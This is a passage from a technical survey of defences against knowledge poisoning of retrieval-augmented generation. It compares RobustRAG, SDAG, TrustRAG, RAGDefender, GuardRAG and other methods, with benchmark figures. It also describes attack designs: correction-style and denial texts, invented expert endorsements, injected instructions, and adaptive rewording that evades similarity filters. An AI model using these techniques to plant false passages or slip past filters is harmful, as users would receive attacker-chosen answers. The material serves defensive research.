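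Rewriting also makes answers harder to check, because a user who follows a citation will find the original passage rather than the text the generator used. An operator can keep both versions and show the original, but if the rewrite introduced an error, the original will look correct and won't explain the wrong answer.

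## Keeping passages apart: RobustRAG and sparse attention

After paraphrasing, the generator still reads all the retrieved passages together in one prompt. A correction-style document can therefore change how the generator uses the other passages by presenting them as outdated. Two defences try to prevent this by keeping the passages apart. With RobustRAG, the generator answers from each passage separately, and the system combines the answers. Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG) leaves the passages in one prompt but blocks attention between them.

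In their developers' tests, both defences greatly reduce the success of a single poisoned text. RobustRAG also has a mathematical guarantee, but only for questions where enough retrieved passages support the correct answer.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG splits the k retrieved passages into groups, with one passage per group by default. The generator answers the question from each group without seeing the others. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" are the same answer in different words. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer two ways to combine free-text answers in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*.

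The keyword method extracts names, numbers and other informative words from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so an attacker can't raise a keyword's count by repeating it within a passage. The system then drops the rare keywords, and the generator writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages.

The other method combines probabilities while the generator is writing. At each step, the generator calculates the probability of every possible next token given each passage separately, and the system adds up these probabilities across passages. If the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by more than a margin η, the system chooses it. Otherwise it relies on parametric knowledge, using the token that the generator would predict without any passages. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, one poisoned passage can change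 the gap between two tokens by at most 1, however persuasive it is.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to one question at a time. Let M(r, a) be the quality of a response r, judged against the reference answer a. With up to m poisoned passages among the k retrieved, the defence is τ-robust on that question if:

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that the attacker could cause

For short answers, M is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Certified accuracy is the share of questions with τ = 1, meaning that no attack of that size can remove the correct answer from the response. The attacker may know the whole system, including the defence and the user's question, and may write anything and place it at any rank.

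The guarantee assumes that at most m of the retrieved passages are poisoned, that the attacker leaves the genuine passages unchanged apart from pushing the lowest-ranked ones out of the top k, and that the generator always picks the most probable token. It does not prevent poisoned texts from being retrieved. A response that contains both the correct answer and the attacker's target answer still counts as correct.

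Computing τ requires the reference answer and the passages from before the attack. A developer can therefore measure certified accuracy on a test set, but an operator can't use it to check whether a live answer is safe.

With the probability method, the correct token is certain to win a step if its lead among the genuine passages exceeds η + m. Xiang and colleagues set η to 0 for short answers, so the lead must be more than 1 at every step to withstand one poisoned passage. If three passages each give "Sam" a probability of 0.9 and no other token competes, the lead is 2.7. A single such passage gives a lead of only 0.9, which one poisoned passage can overturn.

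The tests used 100 questions per set and ten passages per question from Google Search. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with certified accuracy calculated for one poisoned passage. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news:

| Questions | How RobustRAG combines answers | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
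| RealtimeQA, short answer | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

RobustRAG reduced accuracy only slightly on clean questions here, but it could certify only about a third of the short answers. Certification is easier for multiple-choice questions, probably because passages that support the same answer produce the same vote instead of different wordings.

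Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and RobustRAG did better than that against the attacks tested. With one PoisonedRAG-style passage that repeated its false claim ten times, the ASR on Natural Questions fell from 38% to 9% with keywords and 5% with probabilities. Accuracy rose from 33% to 55% and 51%, respectively. *DenialRAG* tests RobustRAG against five single-document attacks and finds that some still succeed.

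The guarantee is weaker if the attacker can edit a genuine page instead of adding a new one, because the edit can remove a correct vote as well as add a false one. For Mistral-7B, certified accuracy with keywords fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions. This case matters for a corpus such as Wikipedia, where changing an existing article may be easier than getting a new one accepted.

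### How added correct passages could help a vote

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for the question about OpenAI's chief executive. Three name Sam Altman, one poisoned passage names Tim Cook, and six discuss the company without naming its chief executive. If the generator reads each passage separately, it answers "Sam Altman" three times, "Tim Cook" once and "I don't know" six times. Altman wins the vote 3 to 1, even if the poisoned passage describes the other three as outdated, because that claim affects only one vote.

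If only one passage names Altman, the vote is tied at 1 to 1. Xiang and colleagues treat such questions as unsolvable for any defence that relies on the passages alone, since even a person couldn't tell from them which answer was right. These questions are common because an ordinary corpus often contains only one or two supporting passages.

Adding correct passages to the corpus would supply the missing votes. If s retrieved passages already support the correct answer, the defender adds c more, and the retriever returns all of them along with m poisoned texts, the correct answer wins when:

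s + c > m

In practice, the generator will sometimes miss the answer in a passage that contains it. Suppose it finds the answer 80% of the time and otherwise says that it doesn't know, while the one poisoned passage always produces the target answer. If these misses are independent, the correct answer wins this often:

| Correct passages retrieved | Vote if the generator reads all of them correctly | Chance that the correct answer wins |
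|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 to 1 | 99% |

Voting and added correct knowledge could each make up for a weakness in the other. Voting lacks passages that support the correct answer, and the defender can add them. CorruptRAG still succeeded on most questions when the generator read five added passages together with the poisoned one. In a vote, each passage would count as one full vote, so the correct answer should win by at least 5 to 1.

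Under the table's assumptions, the combination would also need only three correct passages to outvote a poisoned text on 90% of questions, while enrichment alone would need 49 to keep the text out of the top five that often.

The defender would still have to know the correct answers and keep them current, since outdated passages would outvote a true update. An attacker could also plant more texts to win the vote.

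No one appears to have published a test of the two defences together. Zhang and colleagues tested added correct passages against CorruptRAG, but no voting defence. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest experiment in *ReliabilityRAG*. They removed irrelevant passages from the Natural Questions results so that all 50 retrieved passages were relevant. As they corrupted more of the passages, up to 40%, RobustRAG's accuracy fell much faster than their own method's. But relevant passages don't necessarily state the correct answer, and these weren't written for that purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how well the two defences would work together.

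### Other ways to find a majority

Shen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RobustRAG, argue that keywords and token probabilities lose too much of what the passages contain. In their tests on Natural Questions, the keyword method lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the generator. The loss was larger for long answers. The quality score for short biographies written by GPT-4o mini fell from 81 to 61 out of 100.

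In their alternative, the generator again answers from each passage separately, and the system discards passages that yield "I don't know". A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the generator reads that set together. Clean accuracy on Natural Questions was at most one point below that of the undefended system, and the biography score stayed at 80. With a prompt injection in the top-ranked passage, accuracy was 55% to 60%, compared with 44% to 58% for RobustRAG.

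This method breaks ties in favour of the higher-ranked passage. That makes sense for a search engine that ranks reliable sites first, but it could help the attacker in a plain RAG system. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG texts usually ranked first in the *ToxicRAG* comparison, so a tie between one correct passage and one poisoned passage would usually be resolved in favour of the poisoned one.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *PRA-RAG* to the number of model calls RobustRAG makes. Their method compares the embeddings of many small subsets of the retrieved passages and keeps a subset close to most of the others. It needs more than half of the subsets to be free of poison. If one of ten passages is poisoned, for example, 36 of the 45 possible pairs are clean.

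A clean pair may not contain the answer. If only one genuine passage answers the question, only 8 of those 36 pairs include it. The method might therefore avoid the target answer without finding the correct one. However, it did well on MS-MARCO with a fifth of the passages poisoned, where Tan and colleagues report an ASR of 1% and an accuracy of 71%.

### Separating passages inside the model

In February 2026, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland proposed SDAG in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*. SDAG keeps passages apart without answering from each one separately. A language model processes each token using attention, which draws in information from other tokens. In the usual form, causal attention, each token can use every token before it, so the model's internal representation of the third passage can depend on the first two.

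SDAG changes the attention mask, a grid that specifies which tokens can use which. A token at position r can use a token at position c, no later than r, only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- c is in the task instructions.
- r and c are in the same passage.
- r is in the question or the answer, which come after the passages.

The change takes effect when the model runs and needs no retraining. The generator processes each passage without attending to the others, but it can use all of them when it writes the answer.

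Unlike RobustRAG, SDAG doesn't produce separate answers or limit the influence of any one passage, so it offers no comparable guarantee. When a correction-style document describes the correct answer as outdated, SDAG stops that claim from changing how the model represents later passages, but the claim can still influence the generator when it writes the answer.

Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on 1,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned texts using the PoisonedRAG method. In the main tests, they placed one text directly in the prompt, so the attack always met the retrieval condition. These are the success rates on Natural Questions at k = 5, without SDAG and with it, for three generators and three retrievers:

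| Generator | E5 | Contriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 41% → 17% | 52% → 28% | 53% → 26% |
| Qwen-7B | 50% → 25% | 61% → 40% | 60% → 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 26% | 62% → 39% | 61% → 33% |

The retriever matters even though the poisoned text is always in the prompt, because it determines which genuine passages accompany that text. Attacks succeeded least often with E5, which also gave the highest accuracy.

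With Llama-8B and E5, SDAG lowered the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 68% to 41% and raised accuracy from 15% to 23%. On TriviaQA, the success rate fell from 47% to 20% and accuracy rose from 54% to 69%. On Natural Questions, the success rate fell by 24 points but accuracy rose by only 4, from 33% to 37%, so many of the blocked attacks there must have ended in another wrong answer or no answer.

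Retrieving ten passages instead of five helped much more with SDAG than without it. On HotpotQA, the extra passages lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 28% with SDAG, but only from 68% to 66% without it. Diluting poisoned passages may therefore work better when passages can't influence each other.

The benefit was smaller when Dekel and colleagues added the poisoned text to the corpus and used E5 to retrieve passages. At k = 5, SDAG lowered Llama-8B's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 22% and left accuracy at 36%.

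The paper also gives different figures for what appears to be the same test. For Llama-8B with E5 on Natural Questions at k = 5, the success rate with SDAG is 17% in the main results, 25% in a test of temperature settings (which control randomness) and 27% in a test of where the poisoned text appears. SDAG beats causal attention in every comparison of success rates, but the exact size of its benefit is uncertain.

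### Why blocking attention helps

Dekel and colleagues argue that causal attention lets a poisoned passage corrupt the model's representations of the genuine ones. But in their main tests, the poisoned passage came last, just before the question. Under causal attention, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the poisoned passage couldn't have corrupted those representations even without SDAG.

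They also tested the poisoned passage in first place, where it could influence all the others. If corrupted representations were the main problem, SDAG should help more there than when the poisoned passage comes last. On Natural Questions with E5 at k = 5, it helped about equally, lowering the attack's success rate by 14 to 19 points with the poisoned passage first and by 15 to 18 points with it last. The benefit may come partly from preventing the poisoned passage from drawing on the genuine ones, or from a general change in how the generator uses its passages.

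SDAG also held up when the attacker could adapt. In one test, GPT-4o received SDAG's earlier answer and could rewrite the poisoned text to contradict it, making it more like a correction-style document. The attack succeeded on 17% of Natural Questions with SDAG and 40% without it, about the same as the ordinary attack. Dekel and colleagues didn't test SDAG against CorruptRAG itself.

SDAG also helped Llama-70B, a much larger model, reducing the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 39% to 18%. The results for Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering, are harder to interpret because string matching can't show which answer the model chose when a response contains both the correct answer and the attacker's. On TriviaQA without SDAG, it had an accuracy of 80% and an attack success rate of 81%, so at least 61% of its responses must have contained both.

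### One poisoned text or several

RAGDefender, which filters the retrieved passages before the generator reads them, relies on similarities between poisoned texts, so it has less to go on when the attacker plants only one. Dekel and colleagues compared it with SDAG and with Discern&Answer, which prompts the generator to identify reliable passages. These are the attack success rates with Llama-8B and E5 at k = 5:

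| Defence | HotpotQA, one poisoned text | HotpotQA, two | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 77% | 41% | 52% |
| Discern&Answer | 64% | 74% | 38% | 47% |
| RAGDefender | 70% | 32% | 33% | 19% |
| SDAG | 41% | 63% | 17% | 39% |
| SDAG with RAGDefender | 50% | 28% | 17% | 16% |

RAGDefender was much better at stopping two poisoned texts than one. With one poisoned text, it lowered accuracy from 15% to 10% on HotpotQA and from 33% to 28% on Natural Questions, probably because it removed genuine passages and kept the poisoned one. SDAG's protection, by contrast, weakened considerably when the attacker added a second text.

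An operator usually doesn't know how many texts an attacker has planted, so the worst case matters. Combining SDAG and RAGDefender gives the best worst case on HotpotQA, at 50%, compared with 63% for SDAG alone and 70% for RAGDefender alone. But against a single planted text on HotpotQA, SDAG works better without RAGDefender.

RAGDefender's weakness against a single poisoned text also depends on k. With ten passages, it lowered the success rate of single-text attacks on HotpotQA to 25%, slightly below SDAG's 28%. When three of ten passages were poisoned on Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 43% with SDAG, 20% with RAGDefender and 14% with both.

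### Questions that need several passages

Some questions can only be answered by combining passages. For example, one passage might name the university that employed a scientist, and another might give the university's location. If a user asked which city the scientist worked in, RobustRAG would get "I don't know" for each passage. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but they haven't tested this, and a mistake in the first answer could make the next question wrong.

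SDAG handles these questions better because the generator can use all the passages when it writes the answer. Dekel and colleagues tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions that require at least two documents, giving the generator only the documents it needed and no poison:

| Generator | Causal attention | SDAG | SDAG after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 78% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen-7B | 78% | 75% | 79% |
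| Mistral-7B | 79% | 73% | 80% |

SDAG lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points, probably because these models had been trained with causal attention. Dekel and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models with the new mask on 1,000 training questions, which more than recovered the loss. However, they compared the fine-tuned models with causal-attention models that had not been fine-tuned. Llama-8B's gain of 21 points may come largely from training on HotpotQA questions, so a fair comparison would require fine-tuning both versions. Dekel and colleagues also report the fine-tuned models' accuracy only without an attack.

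Without fine-tuning, the loss on clean questions could outweigh the gain under attack. Llama-8B lost 7 points of accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions and gained 8 under a single-text attack, so overall accuracy would improve only if attackers targeted nearly half of all questions. This is a rough estimate because the two tests used different sets of passages. An operator might still accept the loss, because SDAG reduced the rate of attacker-chosen answers by 27 points, and those answers may do more harm than ordinary mistakes.

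RobustRAG lets the operator trade protection for accuracy by changing the size of its passage groups. With Mistral-7B, the probability method lowered clean accuracy on RealtimeQA by 7 points when each passage was in its own group. Groups of three removed this loss but reduced certified accuracy, because a poisoned passage can influence the others in its group.

In tests with Mistral-7B, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Answering from ten passages separately doesn't take ten times as long, because each call processes only one passage. But the probability method is impractical with some commercial models. Xiang and colleagues didn't try it with GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a new call for every token and every passage.

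SDAG avoids the repeated calls, and other researchers had already used similar masks to make RAG more efficient. But SDAG requires control over the model's attention mask, so an operator who uses a commercial model through an API can't add it. The keyword version of RobustRAG needs only the model's written answers, so it works with these models too.

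## Filtering suspect passages: TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG

RobustRAG and SDAG let the generator read a poisoned passage but limit its influence, whereas a filter tries to remove the passage beforehand. TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG all look for retrieved passages that are unusually similar to each other, because an attacker who plants five texts for one question has to make the same false claim five times. If the attacker plants only one text, there are no other planted texts for it to resemble. TrustRAG still did well against single texts in its developers' tests, mainly because its second step compares the passages with the generator's parametric knowledge.

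### How the filters find a group

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, found that the average cosine similarity on MS-MARCO was 0.976 between two poisoned passages and 0.309 between two clean ones. *GuardRAG* reports the same pattern for three attacks on three question sets, with the poisoned passages closer to each other than to the clean ones in 896 of 900 cases.

TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first sorts the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two clusters, using the standard K-means algorithm, and treats the more tightly packed cluster as suspect. Before discarding that cluster, it checks how similar the passages are in meaning, using cosine similarity, and in wording, using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The wording check is meant to stop the filter discarding a cluster of clean passages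 that happens to include one poisoned text.

RAGDefender, the filter that Kim and colleagues built, first estimates how many passages are poisoned and then chooses which ones to remove. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. Sort the n retrieved passages into two clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. Let s be the size of the smaller cluster.
2. Find the five most distinctive words in the retrieved passages, using a standard weighting called TF-IDF. Count the passages that contain at least three of them, and call this number t.
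3. If t is at most n/2, assume that the smaller cluster is the poisoned one and set the estimate N to s. Otherwise, set N to n − s.
4. Rank all pairs of passages by similarity and keep the top N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or one pair if this number is zero.
5. Score each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the kept pairs it belongs to, and remove the N passages with the highest scores.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. Four of the five retrieved passages name the wrong city and one is about Paris. The four false passages form one cluster and share the words "capital" and "France", so N is 4. The six most similar pairs all come from these four passages, and the filter removes all four.

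For questions that need several passages, RAGDefender estimates N differently. It calculates the mean and median similarity of each passage to the others, then sets N to the number of passages for which both are above the overall level.

GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates. It then measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. It uses the midpoint of that gap as the threshold for joining passages into clusters. In one example, the five poisoned passages had nearest-neighbour distances of 0.32 to 0.36, and the next distance was 0.61. The threshold was therefore 0.49, which put the poisoned passages in one cluster and left every clean passage on its own.

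GuardRAG then gives each cluster a suspicion score:

score = relevance × log(size + 1) × compactness

Relevance is the similarity between the question and the centre of the cluster, and compactness is roughly the inverse of the passages' average distance from that centre. The filter considers only clusters of at least three passages and removes the one with the highest score. If no cluster is that large, it keeps every passage.

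### One text leaves nothing to compare

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of retrieved passages that were poisoned before and after TrustRAG's clustering step. These are the results for PoisonedRAG texts that include the question:

| Poisoned texts planted (m) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% → 19.0% | 20.0% → 17.0% | 19.6% → 17.0% |
| 2 | 39.8% → 0.0% | 40.0% → 0.0% | 38.4% → 1.0% |
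| 3 | 59.0% → 0.0% | 60.0% → 0.0% | 56.4% → 1.0% |
| 4 | 78.0% → 0.0% | 80.0% → 2.0% | 74.4% → 5.0% |
| 5 | 95.8% → 1.0% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 2.0% |

The filter removed nearly all the poison when the attacker planted two texts, but almost none when the attacker planted one. Its success depends on how many poisoned texts the retriever returns. When Zhou and colleagues left the question out of the poisoned texts, the retriever returned only about one of every two planted texts on Natural Questions. The filter then reduced the poisoned share from 21.8% to 8.0%, whereas it reduced the share to zero when the retriever usually returned both texts.

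RAGDefender cannot reliably remove a single poisoned passage, even when it correctly estimates that there is only one (N = 1). Its formula then considers only the most similar pair of passages. If both are clean, it removes a clean passage. If one is poisoned, the two have the same score, so the formula gives no basis for choosing which to remove.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless report an attack success rate (ASR) of only 20% for one poisoned passage on HotpotQA, with Vicuna-7B as the generator. They don't report accuracy, or the ASR without the filter. Dekel and colleagues, who tested RAGDefender alongside SDAG, measured an ASR of 70% for one poisoned passage on the same question set. The two tests used different generators and different clean passages. Kim and colleagues gave each question two passages containing the facts needed to answer it, which may have protected the generator even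 when the filter kept the poison.

GuardRAG can't single out one or two poisoned texts, because it removes only clusters of three or more. It can remove a lone poisoned text only by discarding at least two clean passages with it. The paper tests attacks with three and five poisoned texts, but not with a single text. With Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA, the filter lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 3% against three poisoned texts and from 77% to 6% against five.

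### Checking passages against what the model knows

TrustRAG leaves single texts for its second step. The generator first writes a passage of fewer than 50 words from its parametric knowledge, or states that it doesn't know. It then combines this passage with the retrieved ones, leaving out any that seem irrelevant, contradictory or manipulative. Finally, the generator receives the combined information and its own passage, with a warning that the outside information may be unreliable, and answers the question.

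These are the results for one PoisonedRAG text among five passages, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. The last column shows how many questions the model answered correctly without any retrieved passages:

| Question set | ASR, no defence | ASR, clustering only | ASR, both steps | Accuracy, both steps | Accuracy, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 70% |
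| HotpotQA | 81% | 47% | 18% | 66% | 38% |
| MS-MARCO | 70% | 47% | 11% | 83% | 75% |

The second step provides most of the protection. With GPT-4o, the clustering step alone changed the ASR by at most 4 points, while both steps together lowered it to 4–8%. Clustering alone lowered the ASR more with Llama, which is hard to explain because the filter rarely removed a lone poisoned text.

Parametric knowledge was especially important. Without the passage the model writes from memory, the ASR on Natural Questions rose from 9% to 34%, and accuracy fell from 82% to 50%. AstuteRAG, which also uses parametric knowledge but has no clustering step, had an ASR of 11% on the same questions. AstuteRAG's MS-MARCO figures in the paper are less reliable because they are identical to InstructRAG's on HotpotQA, probably because of a copying error.

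The results therefore depend on the model often being able to answer the questions without retrieval. HotpotQA had the lowest accuracy without retrieval and the highest remaining ASR. Smaller models were also less protected on HotpotQA, with an ASR of 23% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 28% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

A company's internal files mostly contain facts that no public model has learned. When asked about these facts, the model should write that it doesn't know, so the check has nothing to compare the passages with. Recent events are even harder to handle, because a model that relies on what it learned in training would reject genuine updates along with false corrections.

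Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on Reddit posts that contain ordinary human mistakes. It raised accuracy from 27% to 72% and lowered the share of answers repeating the mistake from 44% to 12%. These results are encouraging for common misconceptions, which a model's training may already contradict. Zhou and colleagues didn't test correction-style documents. *DenialRAG* tests TrustRAG against more persuasive single texts.

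The second step also makes answers slower. TrustRAG needs three model calls and takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG. RAGDefender makes no extra calls to a language model and took about 0.8 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

### Four poisoned passages for every clean one

In RAGDefender's best-known test, on Natural Questions, poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones by four to one. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the generator, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate from 89% to 2%. Kim and colleagues report 69% with RobustRAG and 24% with Discern&Answer.

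Neither comparison is quite fair. RobustRAG isn't meant to work when most passages are poisoned. Discern&Answer ran on its own specially trained generator, so its 24% is not a result for Gemini. The fall from 89% to 2% is still large. The filter also worked well with other retrievers. In a separate comparison of three retrievers in the same setting, ASR was 3% or 4% and accuracy was between 68% and 75%.

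The filter worked better as the proportion of poisoned passages increased, up to a point. Averaged over six generators, the ASR on Natural Questions fell from 10% with equal numbers of poisoned and clean passages to 5% with six times as many poisoned as clean. On HotpotQA, it rose to 82% for one generator when there were a hundred poisoned passages for every clean one. An attacker would have little reason to plant so many, and monitoring would probably detect them.

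The four-to-one result has little bearing on a single-document attack, in which, at k = 5, four of the five retrieved passages are clean.

### Clean passages lost to the filter

TrustRAG's clustering step removed 14% of the clean passages on Natural Questions, 20% on HotpotQA and 28% on MS-MARCO when one of the five passages was poisoned. It removed similar shares when there was no attack. These figures are for SimCSE, one of three embedding models that Zhou and colleagues compared.

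Without the wording check, the filter found more of the single poisoned texts, but it also removed about half of the clean passages. K-means always produces two clusters, even if the passages contain no real groups, so a filter that always discarded one of them would lose many clean passages. The wording check prevents much of this loss, but it also lets the single poisoned text through.

The lost passages matter less once TrustRAG adds the model's own knowledge. With no attack, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions was 71% without a defence, 65% after clustering and 82% after clustering and adding the model's knowledge. Accuracy would probably not recover this way on questions the model can't answer from memory.

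RAGDefender's rule for single-passage questions also produces two clusters every time, so N is at least 1 and the filter always removes something. If most of the clean passages share the same key words, as passages on one topic often do, the filter removes as many passages as the larger cluster contains, which is at least three out of five. Kim and colleagues found this did little harm when there was no attack. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 2% with Gemini and didn't change with the other generators.

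The reported figures for clean passages under attack are hard to reconcile. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned passages on Natural Questions, the filter misclassified clean passages in only 0.54% of cases. With 20 poisoned passages and five clean ones, it detected 94% of the poisoned passages, or about 19, but estimated on average that there were 21.4. Since it removes as many passages as it estimates, two or three of those removed must have been clean, which is about half of the clean passages.

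*GuardRAG* reports smaller losses of clean passages. Against five black-box PoisonedRAG texts, the filter removed 3% of them on HotpotQA, 6% on Natural Questions and 10% on MS-MARCO. With no attack, it removed 11%. In one example, though, five poisoned passages and four correct ones about the location of a Pennsylvania town were in the same cluster. The filter removed all nine and left one irrelevant passage. The generator still answered correctly, presumably from parametric knowledge.

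Filtering works particularly poorly when correct passages closely resemble each other. When the test corpus contained paraphrases of the correct passages and no poison, GuardRAG removed 36% of the clean passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The filter couldn't distinguish sources that agreed from poisoned texts that repeated a claim.

The passages that a defender adds in correct knowledge expansion would resemble one another, so a similarity filter could remove them and keep a single poisoned text. None of the three papers tests this combination. An operator using both defences could mark the added passages as verified and exempt them from the filter, provided that an attacker can't forge the mark.

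### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows that a filter looks for similar passages can make the planted texts less alike. Zhou and colleagues tried this by varying the content, reasoning and style of the poisoned texts. With five such texts on HotpotQA, clustering lowered the poisoned share only from 88% to 50%. The second step kept the attack success rate to 18%, compared with 4% for the original texts without the question.

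On Natural Questions, the varied texts were much harder to retrieve and filled only 29% of the places before filtering. Zhou and colleagues conclude that texts varied enough to escape the filter are less effective. They call this an adaptive attack, but they didn't use feedback from the filter to improve the texts or try to defeat the check against parametric knowledge.

Kim and colleagues tested an attacker who minimised the similarity between poisoned passages, with two poisoned passages for every clean one on MS-MARCO. The attack success rate was 97% without RAGDefender and 15% with it. Attacks that replaced words with synonyms, changed the sentence structure or combined these methods succeeded 8% to 13% of the time. In another test on Natural Questions, the attacker planted several groups of texts, each supporting a different wrong answer, and succeeded 18% of the time.

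*GuardRAG* includes the most demanding of these tests. The attacker wrote 15 candidate texts for each question and used feedback from the defence to choose five that would be retrieved but not cluster tightly. GuardRAG removed 72% of the retrieved poisoned texts and lowered the ASR from 77% to 23%. The ASR was 6% against a simpler attacker who split five texts into groups of three and two.

In all of these adaptive tests, the attacker planted several texts. Planting only one is simpler and removes the similarity between planted texts, but none of the three papers tests CorruptRAG, the attack designed to work with a single text.

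### Judging each passage on its own

A filter that examines each passage separately can work even when only one retrieved passage is poisoned. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) proposes FilterRAG, in which a small language model answers the question from one passage at a time. The filter then counts the words in the passage that are close in meaning to words in the question or the model's answer, and divides the count by the number of different words in the passage. It removes passages that score 0.2 or more, because a poisoned text usually packs the question's terms and the target answer into a few sentences. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines this score with perplexity and other measures in a trained classifier.

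With GPT-4 on MS-MARCO, FilterRAG lowered PoisonedRAG's ASR from 82% to 9% and raised accuracy from 17% to 84%, close to the 85% measured without poison. With the threshold at 0.1, accuracy fell to 62% because the filter removed too many clean passages, and at 0.3 the ASR rose to 20%. Edemacu and colleagues planted five texts per question and gave the filter two poisoned and two clean passages each time. Their main tests don't cover questions with only one planted text or an attacker who knows the filter. The score should work equally well on a lone text of the same kind, but a longer poisoned text with a wider vocabulary would score lower, and a short genuine passage that answers the question directly could score high enough to be removed.

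### Defences inside the retriever

RAGPart and RAGMask are meant to stop the retriever from returning poisoned documents, and they also examine documents individually. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds each fragment and averages the embeddings in different combinations. Averaging three fragments in pairs, for example, gives each document three embeddings. The system searches with each set of embeddings and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. If the attacker's additions are in one fragment, averaging dilutes them. RAGMask instead retrieves more documents than it needs and hides a few tokens at a time. If hiding some tokens sharply lowers a document's similarity to the question, RAGMask deletes them and ranks the documents again.

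*RAGPart & RAGMask* reports that both defences consistently made attacks less successful with four retrievers and four kinds of poisoning, on questions from Natural Questions and a set of financial questions. It counts an attack as successful if the retriever returned at least one poisoned document, whether or not the answer changed, so its success rates aren't comparable with the ASRs for the other filters.

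The attacks also started from documents unrelated to the question and added text to make the retriever return them. Both defences suit that situation, because the added text makes the document rank highly. But if a short false passage is about the right subject, all its fragments would resemble the question, and deleting the words that make passages relevant could damage genuine ones too.

The paper also compares the two defences with paraphrasing documents before retrieval. Paraphrasing with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was effective against strings chosen by an optimisation program. A perplexity filter also caught those strings but, as in the PoisonedRAG tests, missed fluent poisoned text.

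## Five single-document attacks against five defences: the DenialRAG tests

In *DenialRAG* (August 2026), Abay Zhurekbay, Tao Liu and Fan Li tested five defences against five single-document attacks, using the same questions and retriever throughout. They report that every defence let some attacks through. RobustRAG was the most dependable, and rephrasing the question made little difference. AstuteRAG gave almost full protection with one generator and hardly any with another.

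### Five kinds of claim

Zhurekbay and colleagues planted one text per question (m = 1) and retrieved five passages (k = 5). They took 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, keeping only those that the system answered correctly without an attack. Their attacker could write at most 100 words.

The attacks differ in what the planted text claims. These are the success rates without a defence for three OpenAI models, averaged over the three question sets:

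| Attack | Claim in the planted text | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | The target answer is correct | 34% | 54% | 41% |
| AuthChain | Experts or institutions (invented) confirm the target answer | 52% | 63% | 38% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | The correct answer is outdated and the target answer has replaced it | 46% | 84% | 79% |
| PIA-direct | An instruction to give the target answer | 45% | 94% | 55% |
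| DenialRAG | The correct answer is a mistake, for a stated reason | 52% | 69% | 40% |

DenialRAG and CorruptRAG both name the correct answer, but DenialRAG mainly presents it as an error, while CorruptRAG presents it as out of date. This makes DenialRAG less novel than Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest when they write that earlier attacks avoid the correct answer or treat it only indirectly.

The difference seems to matter more with stronger models. A generator that learned the correct answer in training can use it to reject a claim that the answer was always wrong, but not to check whether the answer has changed since. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest this is why DenialRAG's average success rate fell from 84% with four cheaper models to 53% with four stronger ones, while CorruptRAG-AK's fell only from 77% to 65%.

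Newer models weren't consistently safer. With GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 76% of Natural Questions, 91% of HotpotQA and 69% of MS-MARCO, compared with 44%, 57% and 36% with the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 was also more vulnerable than GPT-4o to all five attacks.

### How InstructRAG and AstuteRAG work

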